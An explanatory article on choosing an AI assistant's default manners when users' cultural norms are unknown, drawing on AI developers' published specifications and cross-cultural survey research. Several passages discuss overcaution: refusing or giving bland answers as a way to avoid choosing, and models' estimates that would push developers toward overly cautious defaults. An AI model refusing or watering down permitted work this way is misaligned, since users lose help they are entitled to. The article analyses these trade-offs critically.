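# Choosing an AI assistant's default behavior when the user's norms are unknown

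## What a default is and why the user's norms are often unknown

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. Its default behavior is what it does when no instruction or context indicates what to do. Developers set defaults for length, layout, units of measurement and much else. Defaults for manners are harder to set, because people disagree about what is polite, proper or offensive, and the assistant usually cannot tell which view the user holds.

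Suppose someone types "Write a two-minute toast for my friend's wedding" and adds nothing about the couple, the guests or the place. The assistant has to make assumptions about several things the user never mentioned. If it ends the toast by asking everyone to raise a glass of champagne, it assumes that the guests drink, or at least don't mind. If it includes a story about the groom's terrible cooking, it assumes that teasing counts as affection. It also takes a position on religion whether or not it asks God to bless the marriage, and some families would notice if God were left out. A toast that doesn't mention the grandparents will pass without remark at some receptions and look like bad upbringing at others.

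A norm is a shared, mostly unwritten expectation about what behavior is proper in a situation. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning in language models, gives two typical examples: guests accept the refreshments a host offers, and younger people defer to older relatives in family discussions. A norm group is a set of users who would judge the same response in roughly the same way, and it need not match a country. For example, a Baptist teetotaler in Tennessee and a Muslim engineer in Jakarta may agree about a response that involves champagne but disagree about one that includes a joke about cooking.

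An override is an instruction or contextual cue that replaces the default. "Neither of them drinks" is an instruction. A remark that the reception follows a service at the mosque is a cue, and a less certain one. The April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice and so implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The October edition (2025) separates such defaults from "root-level rules", which are not defaults in the sense used here because users and developers cannot lift them.

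### Why the assistant lacks the information

A user's first message usually contains only a small part of what they eventually specify. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) studied conversations with at least five user messages and found that the first held a median of 24.5% of the user's eventual content words in a commercial collection, and 18.2% in PRISM, a public set of conversations with participants from many countries. Tannenbaum also tracked nine kinds of explicit cue, including budget, place, time and intended use. The first message contained every kind of cue that would appear in the conversation in only 15.7% of the commercial conversations and 12.2% of those in PRISM. None of the nine kinds concerns manners, so the evidence is indirect, and some details will have occurred to users only after they saw an answer. Still, users are probably less likely to state their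 norms early than their budget, because they know a stranger needs to be told their budget but may not realize the same is true of their norms.

Many conversations end after a single request and reply, so the user sees only the assistant's default behavior. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such conversations make up over 60% of one older public collection and 67% of another.

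People also leave out what they think the listener already knows. The philosopher Paul Grice called this the maxim of quantity, by which speakers give as much information as the exchange needs. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), which tests advice for people who have fewer options than they appear to on paper, builds its scenarios on this habit. A refugee may ask how to treat a burn without mentioning that they are undocumented. A family's manners are at least as easy to leave out. Someone whose relatives have never served alcohol at a wedding has no reason to think it needs mentioning.

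To measure what users leave unsaid, Jin and colleagues had 1,058 people chat with an assistant and privately note their reasons for each message and their reactions to each reply. A judging model then scored, from 1 to 5, how well the messages covered the notes. The messages scored 3.22 for reasons and 2.00 for reactions. When three frontier models were used to infer the notes from the conversation, their output overlapped only partly with the notes, scoring 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. The private notes also contained about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, while the messages in the same conversations contained 450. A developer who reads silence as approval will therefore overrate the default. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people correct conversational agents, found that users alternated between making very short corrections and giving up altogether. Users can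 override a default, but a developer cannot count on them to do so.

When users don't state their norms, an assistant has only indirect signs of them, mainly language and name. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that the same question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. A request in English narrows the possibilities even less.

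Names are uneven evidence of who a user is. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, had four models guess the ethnicity of job applicants from an honorific and a name alone. The models identified Arab names in 93.5% of answers and Black names in 45.8%. Knowing a user's ethnicity also doesn't settle what their norms are. *Presumed Cultural Identity*, by Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), notes that immigrants and children of mixed families may have a name from one culture and have grown up in another. When these researchers gave models the name Maria, some suggestions leaned toward Mexico and others toward the United States, Italy, Spain or Brazil. In *Insidious by Design* (2026), a model given only the name of Sioux McKenna, a South African education researcher, wrote a story about a woman in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna was logged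 in under her own account, the same model put the character in Makhanda, drinking rooibos tea. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, by Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, compared six ways of signaling who a user is and found that responses varied enough between them to change conclusions about bias.

The toast request contains no cue to the user's country, and such a lack of evidence seems to be a bigger obstacle at this stage than weak inference. For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations for users from ten countries and varied how many cues to the country each one contained. With no cue, models almost never identified the country. One cue, such as the name of a local shop, raised accuracy to around 80%, and two made it nearly perfect.

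### Why the assistant cannot leave the matter open

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible. The assistant still has to produce one of these behaviors, and its training determines which one if the developer does not choose.

Miao and colleagues found that models mostly answered "unknown" when asked to name the user's country without any clues, with exceptions such as one version of the Chinese model Qwen, which named the United States 94% of the time. When asked for a temperature or a distance, also without clues, the models gave mostly metric units. A model can therefore decline to guess where the user lives and still default to a particular system of units. Pawar and colleagues similarly found that when the prompt included no name, models'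 suggestions about food, clothing and traditions drew disproportionately on a few cultures, including those of the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy.

A default that nobody chose can also change without notice. Yang and colleagues compared two 2024 releases of GPT-4o on requirements that the prompts left out, and found that the later release was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. Skimmability is a matter of layout, but nothing suggests that a model's manners are more stable when prompts leave them unspecified.

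An assistant can't avoid choosing a default by refusing. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI's position that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." Hardly any assistant would refuse to write a wedding toast, but it might well write a bland one that offers only congratulations and best wishes. Some guests would find that tactful, but others would find it cold, and a family that expects a blessing would notice that it was missing. Asking the user postpones the choice but takes an extra turn, and some users will find the question fussy.

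### Three uncertainties

An assistant that does not know its user's norms may be missing any of three things, and different evidence supplies each.

An AI assistant may not know which group the user belongs to, though cues help. If a user asking about a wedding adds that it is in Seoul, the assistant can rule out many possibilities, though not all, since the user may be a foreign colleague of the groom and the guests may come from several countries.

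An assistant may not know what the group's norms are. Knowing that the wedding is in Seoul does not tell it whether guests there would welcome a joke about the groom. Surveys help somewhat, but Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, call them imperfect proxies because people can hold nominally identical values and act on them very differently depending on the setting. Two societies may both report respect for elders, while only one expects the toast to begin with the grandparents. Measurements of how closely a model matches a culture also vary with how the model is asked to respond. In the same study, GPT-4o answered survey questions as a person from India would, and its similarity to real Indian answers was 0.58 when it only chose an answer and 0.63 when it reasoned first. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that a model's better command of a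 language does not automatically bring its answers closer to the values of the people who speak it.

The assistant also may not know how closely this particular user follows the group's norms. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave social dilemmas to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked them separately what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to break a norm in what they said they would do than in what they judged appropriate, and the reverse was true of Americans, though the gaps were modest. Participants also agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country. The researchers suggest that people may notice more variety close to home. This disagreement makes it harder to look up the right answer by country, since the insiders an assistant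 would most like to consult are also the most likely to disagree. An assistant can therefore guess the user's group correctly, describe its norms accurately, and still write the wrong toast for this couple.

### What a choice of manners does not settle

Some of what a user leaves unsaid concerns law and circumstance rather than norms. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a doctoral student in the United States who can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban may tell her to apply for an emergency visa. They also note that a stateless person who follows advice to go to the police may risk detention. These answers would be wrong under any group's norms because they get the law or the user's circumstances wrong. The model should get those facts right or admit that it doesn't know them.

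A polite tone does not guarantee safe advice. Of the 15 models in *HearsayBench*, GPT-6.1-Sol had the best score for tone, 4.76 out of 5, but averaged only 3.08 for the safety of its advice, which was also the best result.

Units of measurement are closer to facts than to manners because, as Miao and colleagues point out, they are standardized within a country and cultural norms are not. A breach of manners is harder to classify when it brings real punishment. *HearsayBench* counts advice as social harm if it could turn a user's family, employer or community against them. A cultural default can cover a joke that makes an aunt wince. If the same joke could get the speaker thrown out of the family, the assistant has to consider harm, which a default about humor doesn't address.

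### Four candidate rules

In October 2026 OpenAI added a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that cannot tell which norms are relevant needs a further rule for choosing. There are four main candidates:

- The assistant takes the most cautious option, the response that says, does or permits least.
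- The assistant follows the norms of the modal user, the most common kind of user in a stated population.
- The assistant applies the reasonable-person standard, the legal test that measures conduct against what a reasonable person would do in the circumstances.
- The assistant minimizes the worst outcome across groups, either the worst offense or the worst regret.

Offense here means the harm a response does by breaking a user's norms, regardless of how useful the response is. A group's regret is how much worse the assistant's response was for that group than the best available response, so a useless answer can cause regret without offending anyone.

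The most cautious option can differ from the least offensive one, though the two are easy to confuse. Caution depends only on the act, so a developer can rank three toasts by how much each one risks saying without knowing anything about the guests. Ranking them by offense requires some estimate of who is listening, because offense depends on how people receive the act. The two rankings agree when every norm is a prohibition, because a toast that says less has fewer chances to break one. They differ once some norm requires the speaker to say something. For example, a two-line toast that names nobody is more cautious than a longer one that thanks both sets of parents, but it is more offensive at a wedding where the parents expect to be thanked.

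## What published AI specifications already decide

A developer who builds on an existing model cannot choose freely among these four rules, because the company that trained the model has already made some of the choices. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, both contain passages relevant to manners, but they differ in how much they let a developer or user change.

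Both documents describe intended behavior, and models fall short of it. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the *Model Spec*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports the same admission about the version of October 29, 2026. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against three published specifications. It mainly had each model grade its own answers by its own developer's rules, and still found gaps between the answers and the rules. Anyone who relies on a published default should therefore also test whether the model follows it.

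### Who can change a default

OpenAI gives each section of the *Model Spec* a level of authority, and gives each message one too, according to who sent it. An instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level. Between two instructions at the same level, the later one wins. The October 2025 edition has five levels:

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, unless OpenAI revises the document | No content that demeans people for their religion, race or other protected traits |
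| System | OpenAI, for a particular product or age group | No erotica or extreme gore outside contexts such as art, science and news |
| Developer | Businesses that build on the model | Information, but no definitive advice, on legal, medical and financial matters |
| User | Developers and users, if they say so explicitly | No gratuitous abuse, and no white lies |
| Guideline | Developers and users, explicitly or through context | No swearing |

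Text that a user quotes or attaches has no authority over the assistant. If someone pastes in an email in which a bride's mother asks for a blessing, the assistant should treat the request as information about the wedding, not as an instruction.

For manners, the most important distinction is between user-level defaults and guidelines. Contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. OpenAI prohibits white lies at user level, and it wants the assistant to give constructive criticism when a user shares a poem. In some norm groups, frank criticism of an acquaintance's poem is rude and a little false praise is good manners. The assistant can soften its criticism for a user from such a group, but it can't give false praise unless the user asks for it.

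A developer can override a user-level default without the user knowing. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The assistant should give the distance in kilometers and say that it can't answer in miles, because not mentioning the conflict would mislead the user. The same reasoning would apply to a wedding app whose developer bans religious language. If a user asks for a blessing, the assistant should say that it left one out, unless the developer has marked the instruction as confidential.

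A model could in theory derive many defaults from general principles. OpenAI writes them down because, it argues, deriving them mid-conversation is impractical and makes behavior "less predictable for people." It also places as many instructions as possible at guideline level, to give users control and avoid paternalism. This conflicts to some extent with predictability, since a default that gives way to cues is harder to predict than one that gives way only to instructions.

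Predictability is a reason to have a written default, whatever it is. It also somewhat favors the most cautious option, since users can predict a cautious toast more easily than the least offensive one.

### Where the candidate rules appear

In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI uses something close to each of the four candidate rules, depending on the circumstances.

When an instruction is ambiguous, OpenAI wants the assistant to assume that the user's goals and preferences resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being," so that it avoids asking trivial questions. The two standards can conflict. "Average" describes what people in some population are like, which is close to the modal user, although the average of a mixed population may describe nobody in it. "Reasonable" is partly a judgment about what people ought to want or accept, and it echoes the legal standard.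 Where most wedding guests drink, the average user might expect champagne in the toast, while a reasonable user might prefer "raise your glasses," which doesn't assume that every guest is drinking alcohol. OpenAI doesn't say which population it means. The sentence is also about goals and preferences, so applying it to manners is an interpretation.

Some examples in the *Model Spec* are more plainly written for the typical user. If someone asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI approves a reply that begins "Absolutely!" and rejects one that turns to the nation's treatment of marginalized communities. Most people who ask probably want the cheerful answer, but a user whose family mourns on that day may find it tactless. OpenAI also asks the assistant to present "less mainstream" traditions with proper cultural context and respect. Its example is the jirga, a council of elders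 that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. Jirgas are less mainstream only to people outside those areas, so the instruction assumes that the typical user lives elsewhere.

In agentic work, where the assistant takes actions such as booking travel or sending email, OpenAI wants it to minimize the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding when the user's goals or values are unclear. If asked to clear out old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead of deleting them. This resembles the most cautious option, but the assistant also has to consider how likely each misunderstanding is and how much damage it would do. Drafting a toast carries little risk of irreversible harm because the user can edit it before anyone hears it, whereas emailing the toast to 120 guests can't be undone.

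OpenAI's rule for side effects, such as spending money or changing files, is closer to minimizing the worst outcome. If the right trade-off remains unclear, the assistant should make reasonable assumptions while "ensuring acceptability across plausible scenarios." Serving one plausible group badly is therefore enough to rule a response out. Unlike a minimax rule, this test doesn't rank the responses that pass or help choose one when none pass. Because it covers only "plausible" scenarios, it also lets the assistant ignore remote possibilities that a strict worst-case rule would count.

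OpenAI applies similar thinking to ordinary conversation in an example where a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. It rejects a plain "no" because the user may be a parent with a child listening. The approved reply says that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't, then describes the pleasure of finding a surprise under the pillow. An adult who wanted a straight answer loses a little clarity, but that loss would be smaller than the one a plain "no" could cause a listening child, so the reply would probably also satisfy a minimax-regret rule.

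The *Model Spec* doesn't treat offense as decisive, though. In another example, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and requires a one-word answer. OpenAI approves "Yes" and calls this a clear answer "despite it being potentially offensive to some." A rule based only on the most offended group's reaction could lead to a different answer.

OpenAI's Model Spec says the assistant should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. This rule has little to do with manners, because OpenAI reserves the root level mostly for prohibitions on grave harm, lawbreaking and interference with the chain of command. A developer therefore can't cite it to justify bland writing in, for example, a toast. For sensitive subjects, a guideline favors engagement, because OpenAI regards avoiding them as taking a side.

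The closest example to the toast is a request for help with a Valentine's Day card to the user's husband. OpenAI prefers that the assistant ask about tone and shared memories, since a generic card "would not really advance the conversation." But when a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption. Under the general guideline, the assistant weighs the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. A toast is personal, like the card, but a wrong guess does little harm if the user reads the draft first, so the guideline doesn't clearly settle whether to ask.

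### Local custom and local law

OpenAI limits how far its own products can vary their default manners by country. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, it commits that "customization, personalization, and localization" will never override a principle above guideline level, except to comply with the law. Users can still override user-level defaults by asking, so the commitment seems to restrict adjustments made on their behalf.

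A version of ChatGPT for one country could therefore adopt local habits about swearing, which is a guideline matter, but could not start telling white lies just because most people there consider them polite. The developer cannot apply the modal-user rule country by country to any default above the lowest level, even with good evidence of what the local majority expects.

The *Model Spec* gives local law more weight than local custom. The assistant should obey the laws where it is deployed, within OpenAI's commitments on safety and human rights. If a law requires the assistant to omit something the *Model Spec* would otherwise allow, OpenAI wants each affected response to indicate what type of information is missing and why.

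OpenAI applies the limit on localization to its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, but only encourages other developers to follow it. Someone building a wedding app for a single country can instruct the model to follow that country's usual manners, including at user level, as long as the app complies with OpenAI's usage policies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the section containing the limit, on "red-line principles," was unchanged in October 2026.

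### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI revised its Model Spec because models need good judgment in situations that "their instructions don't explicitly address," according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version groups its guidance under five values, and Mowshowitz judges it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is essentially the same. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles, and context can still override guidelines.

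The new default on social norms belongs with the value OpenAI calls care. Newsroom America summarizes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following "relevant social and professional norms," and doing work that people can rely on. Wedding guests are affected by the toast although they never wrote to the assistant, so their norms arguably count alongside the user's. The word "relevant" doesn't settle what to do when the guests disagree.

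OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted or reduced material, such as instructions to love humanity and be curious, was never about style. A developer who relied on the old wording for a warm tone may now need to ask for one. The revision also reworded many passages, so it is worth checking whether the phrase "average, reasonable human being" is still in the current text before relying on it.

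A new subsection on context in OpenAI's Model Spec limits what the assistant may conclude from cues. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, quotes the instruction that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available." The model should also separate what users have said from what it has inferred about them, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. If a user once asked for an alcohol-free menu, the assistant shouldn't conclude that the user never drinks, let alone that the guests at a friend's wedding don't.

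An inferred preference also never outranks an explicit instruction at the same level or above. KIberblick says the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would be serious. Manners can easily be both unclear and sensitive, so a silent guess about a user's religion is hard to defend. A silent guess about whether to tease the groom for his cooking is easier to defend, because most mistakes there are minor and the user can see them in the draft.

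Under a separate restriction reported by Newsroom America, the model should not infer that users or developers want it to argue from a particular perspective, though they can ask it to. Context may therefore change the tone of an answer about arranged marriage, for example, but should not make the answer endorse what the user's community is thought to believe.

The revision moved the section on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. In the 2025 edition, this section contained the rule about acceptability across plausible scenarios. Mowshowitz regrets the move but cites an AI model's assessment that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already authorize. The instruction to treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test, stays at root level.

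Mowshowitz also reports that the model should cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous question where it can. For the toast, the model might offer one version with a blessing and one without. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new text is that many of its examples have an obvious answer for several reasons at once, so they are little help with difficult cases. Conflicts between norm groups are often difficult because each available response has a real downside for somebody.

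### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses that deploy Claude adjust its behavior within those limits, and users adjust it further within what the business allows. But Anthropic leaves more of the choice of defaults to the model's judgment than OpenAI does, and gives it general considerations to weigh.

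One of these considerations is pluralism. Anthropic wants people of many traditions, religions and worldviews to have reason to welcome Claude. Where feasible, Claude should act in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, and should take seriously the views of people who would object. This attention to objectors resembles the rules that minimize the worst outcome. The word "reasonably" adds something like the reasonable-person standard, because it lets Claude discount an objection that no reasonable person would press. Anthropic also says that pluralism does not mean being bland or pleasing everyone, which counts against taking the most cautious option as a general rule.

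The constitution mentions the golden rule and the veil of ignorance as further aids. The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position in society they will occupy. It can support more than one rule. Someone choosing a toast without knowing which guest they would be might protect the guest who would be most offended, or choose the toast that guests would like most on average.

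In another passage, Anthropic suggests that Claude treat its response as a policy, by imagining all the people with different needs and intentions who might send the same message and asking which response would be best overall. The passage mainly concerns dangerous requests. Claude should refuse some of these even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It should grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could follow.

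This approach, if extended to manners, differs from all four candidate rules. It counts every group, unlike the modal-user rule, and considers each group's size, which the worst-outcome rules do not. It can still produce the same results as those rules. If a small group would suffer far more than the others, its interests can decide the policy, as they would under a worst-outcome rule. If everyone has about the same at stake, the largest group's interests will usually decide it, as they would under the modal-user rule.

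The champagne policy is fairly easy to choose. Drinkers lose almost nothing with "Raise your glasses," and it spares everyone else the mention of champagne. The blessing is harder because some senders would miss it and others would resent it. The best policy depends on how many people are on each side and how strongly they feel, and neither company's document gives those figures.

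## Measuring how far norms differ among users

Every candidate rule except the most cautious option requires facts about the users. To follow the modal user, a developer has to know which kind of user is most common. To minimize the worst offense or regret, the developer has to estimate how strongly each group would react. The reasonable-person standard requires some idea of what people ordinarily accept.

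### Whose norms to measure

A developer can measure the norms of current users, possible users, or everyone a response affects, and the results may differ. Current users are the easiest to sample, but the sample leaves out anyone who tried the assistant, disliked how it behaved and left. Possible users matter most before a launch somewhere new. For example, the developer of a wedding app whose customers are mostly in Texas can't learn from them how a toast will sound to guests in Jakarta.

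A toast mainly affects the guests. Suppose one person in ten avoids alcohol. A line about champagne would then not suit about one user in ten, but a reception for 120 would have a dozen guests who don't drink, on average. Abstaining tends to run in families, so some receptions will have no abstainers and others will have many. Even so, the share of toasts heard by at least one person they don't suit is far higher than the share of users they don't suit.

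The developer must also decide whether to count people or requests. If a wedding planner asks for 200 toasts a year and a best man asks for one, counting requests gives the planner 200 times the best man's weight. That is reasonable for estimating the total offense the assistant causes, but misleading for identifying its typical user. Either way, the count should cover only users who make the type of request being studied, since people who want toasts may have different norms from people who want help with code.

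### Grouping people by their judgments

Sorting users by country is convenient because the developer often knows it already, but it works poorly, partly because the same country can look strict about one behavior and relaxed about another. Medical Xpress (2018) reported on a survey of female psychology undergraduates in 12 countries. Only 26% of the Australians thought it inappropriate for a man to ask for sex at a social event, compared with 88% of the Portuguese and all of the Egyptians. But 64% of the Australians objected to a man visiting places because he knows the woman may be there, compared with 7% of the Italians and 6% of the Egyptians.

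*Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such reversals. In its model, a norm depends on how much moral concern a behavior arouses, the type of concern, and how sensitive the society is to that type. The model accounted for 76% of the variance in norms across 19 contentious behaviors in 42 societies. A developer may therefore need to group users differently for different kinds of behavior.

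To find the groups directly, a developer can recruit a varied sample, show everyone the same set of the assistant's responses, and ask how offensive and how useful each one is. People whose ratings rise and fall together belong in the same group. In this invented example, four people rate the offensiveness of three toasts from 0 to 5:

| Rater | Mentions champagne | Teases the groom | Includes a blessing |
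|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, Ohio | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Retired pastor, Ohio | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Student, Lagos | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Nurse, Lagos | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The main disagreement is between people in the same place, so averaging by country hides it. The averages are 2, 2 and 2 for Ohio and 2.5, 2.5 and 2 for Lagos, which makes these people seem to have nearly the same norms and no strong feelings about any toast. When they are grouped by judgment instead, the accountant and the student average 0, 1 and 3.5, and the pastor and the nurse average 4.5, 3.5 and 0.5.

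With hundreds of raters, a clustering program can sort them into groups. Some people rate everything harshly, so it helps to subtract each rater's average before forming the groups, then use the original ratings to measure offense. The developer should also form the groups from half of the responses and check that they predict ratings of the other half, because groups that don't are probably noise.

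No method settles how many groups to use. Dividing the raters into more groups tends to make the worst-off group look worse, partly because small groups have erratic averages, so it is safer to set a minimum group size before seeing the results. To choose a default, the developer needs to know roughly how large each group is and how it reacts, but not which group any individual user belongs to.

### The Global Study of Everyday Norms

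The Global Study of Everyday Norms provides the most detailed evidence on how everyday manners differ around the world. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, 2025) reports the study's survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. The researchers combined 15 behaviors, such as arguing, kissing, bargaining and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, from a funeral to a party. Each participant rated some of the resulting 150 scenarios on a six-point scale, which the researchers recoded to run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each society's average for a scenario is based on about 54 ratings.

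Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that societies largely agreed, and that ratings of appropriateness varied far more between situations than between societies. It gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people everywhere consider inappropriate at a funeral and appropriate while walking down the street. This mostly makes choosing a default easier, since many ordinary choices will suit nearly everybody. It also suggests that an assistant may gain more from learning the user's situation than their country.

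The researchers also asked what someone who disapproved of a behavior would see as the main problem with it. People in very different societies gave similar answers. They tended to call kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies senseless. The researchers compared the more individualistic half of the societies with the less individualistic half, and the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

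Societies differed in how much weight they gave to different problems with a behavior. Those that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, but relatively strict about inconsiderate behavior. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies have looser ones about laughing in the park. Similarly, a crude joke in a wedding toast would probably bother different groups than a toast that lasts 20 minutes.

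The published paper shows each society's average for each scenario only as a shade of color in a large grid, so a developer who needs the figures for laughing at a party in Japan and Brazil, for example, has to get them from the public dataset. The paper prints figures for change over time, which matter because a default can go out of date. In all 22 societies with ratings from 2000 to 2003, crying has since become more acceptable, by an average of 0.56 points. Flirting became less acceptable in most of them, with an average drop of 0.34. These shifts are modest on a scale five points wide, and the overall pattern of ratings changed little in 20 years.

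### What national averages leave out

The survey used convenience samples, meaning people local researchers could reach by email, on social media or through survey firms. At least 55% of the participants were students, another 21.5% did not say whether they were, and the average age was 27. The researchers found negligible differences between students and non-students in moral priorities. National scores also matched those from representative surveys fairly well, with correlations of 0.72 for attitudes to personal freedom and 0.81 for religious belief. These results give decent support for comparing societies, but weaker support for predicting how an individual, such as a grandmother hearing a joke about the groom, will react.

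To satisfy local ethics reviewers, the researchers left out the questions about kissing in the Saudi Arabian survey, and those about both kissing and flirting in the Kuwaiti one. Data is therefore missing for some of the cases where a wrong default might offend most. Only about 15,600 of the participants passed the attention check, and pass rates varied widely between societies, but the main findings held when the researchers excluded everyone who failed.

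An average can also hide disagreement. Suppose two countries both average zero for some scenario. In the first, half the people chose −0.5 and half chose +0.5, so hardly anyone feels strongly. In the second, half chose −2.5 and half chose +2.5, so half the population finds the behavior extremely inappropriate. A table of national averages would show the same entry for both countries, even though the modal-user rule and the worst-outcome rules would treat them very differently.

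The 10 situations don't include a wedding or any behavior by an AI assistant. People may judge a program more or less harshly than a person for the same mistake. Bravansky and colleagues argue that developers should find out which values people hold in relation to a particular AI system, because attitudes to AI vary with its use in ways that general surveys miss. They cite research in which marginalized communities sometimes showed unexpected trust in medical AI. To choose a default, developers would therefore need to ask people to rate the assistant's actual responses.

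Those raters should read whole responses, since free text is harder to score than a multiple-choice answer. When Bravansky and colleagues had GPT-4o write editorials, posts and speeches instead of choosing an option, 29% to 40% of the texts for each country expressed no classifiable position. A toast can be just as hard to classify, and its tone may matter more than any position in it.

### Asking a model to estimate the reactions

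Recruiting raters is slow, so a developer may prefer to ask a language model how each group would react. This works well within one country. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of 555 everyday scenarios and found that models predicted the average rating better than individual people did.

Models do much worse at comparing countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against the Global Study of Everyday Norms. For each society and scenario, they asked each model five times to estimate the average rating people there would give, then averaged the answers.

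For each scenario, they then divided the spread of the model's estimates across societies by the spread in the survey to check whether the model got the size of the differences right. A ratio of 1 would mean the right amount of variation. They also correlated the model's estimates with the survey averages across societies to check whether it correctly identified which societies were stricter.

| Model | Size of differences (1 = correct) | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Average error in rating |
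|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | −0.44 |

All four models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They ranked scenarios within a society well, for example rating laughing at a funeral as worse than laughing at a party, but were poor at predicting which societies object more to a given behavior. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation between societies, and one of 0.23 for about 5%. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

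The negative errors in the last column mean that every model rated behavior as less acceptable than people did. A developer who relied on these estimates would therefore tend to choose overly cautious defaults and to underestimate how much groups disagree.

Accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviors that people often call vulgar, perhaps because writers discuss cultural differences over sex and swearing more openly than differences over ordinary conversation. That explanation is tentative because the survey covered only 15 behaviors. If it is right, a model's guess about who would object to a risqué joke in a toast is more reliable than its guess about who would object to leaving out the grandparents.

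Errors were also smaller for more developed societies, but most of that trend disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings ranged across scenarios.

Translating the questions helped modestly. Across 16 societies and 30 scenarios, prompts in the local survey language reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 points and raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. They also restored between 22% and 69% of the missing variation, but some of this added variation did not match real differences between societies. In a closer look at Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a particularly clean test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between them in either English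 or Arabic.

The researchers tried three other remedies, none of which changed the main result: asking directly how appropriate a behavior was, using a scale from 0 to 100, and asking GPT-5 about university students, who made up most of the survey's respondents. The correlation between GPT-5's answers and the students' ratings was 0.30 when the question specified university students and 0.28 when it was general.

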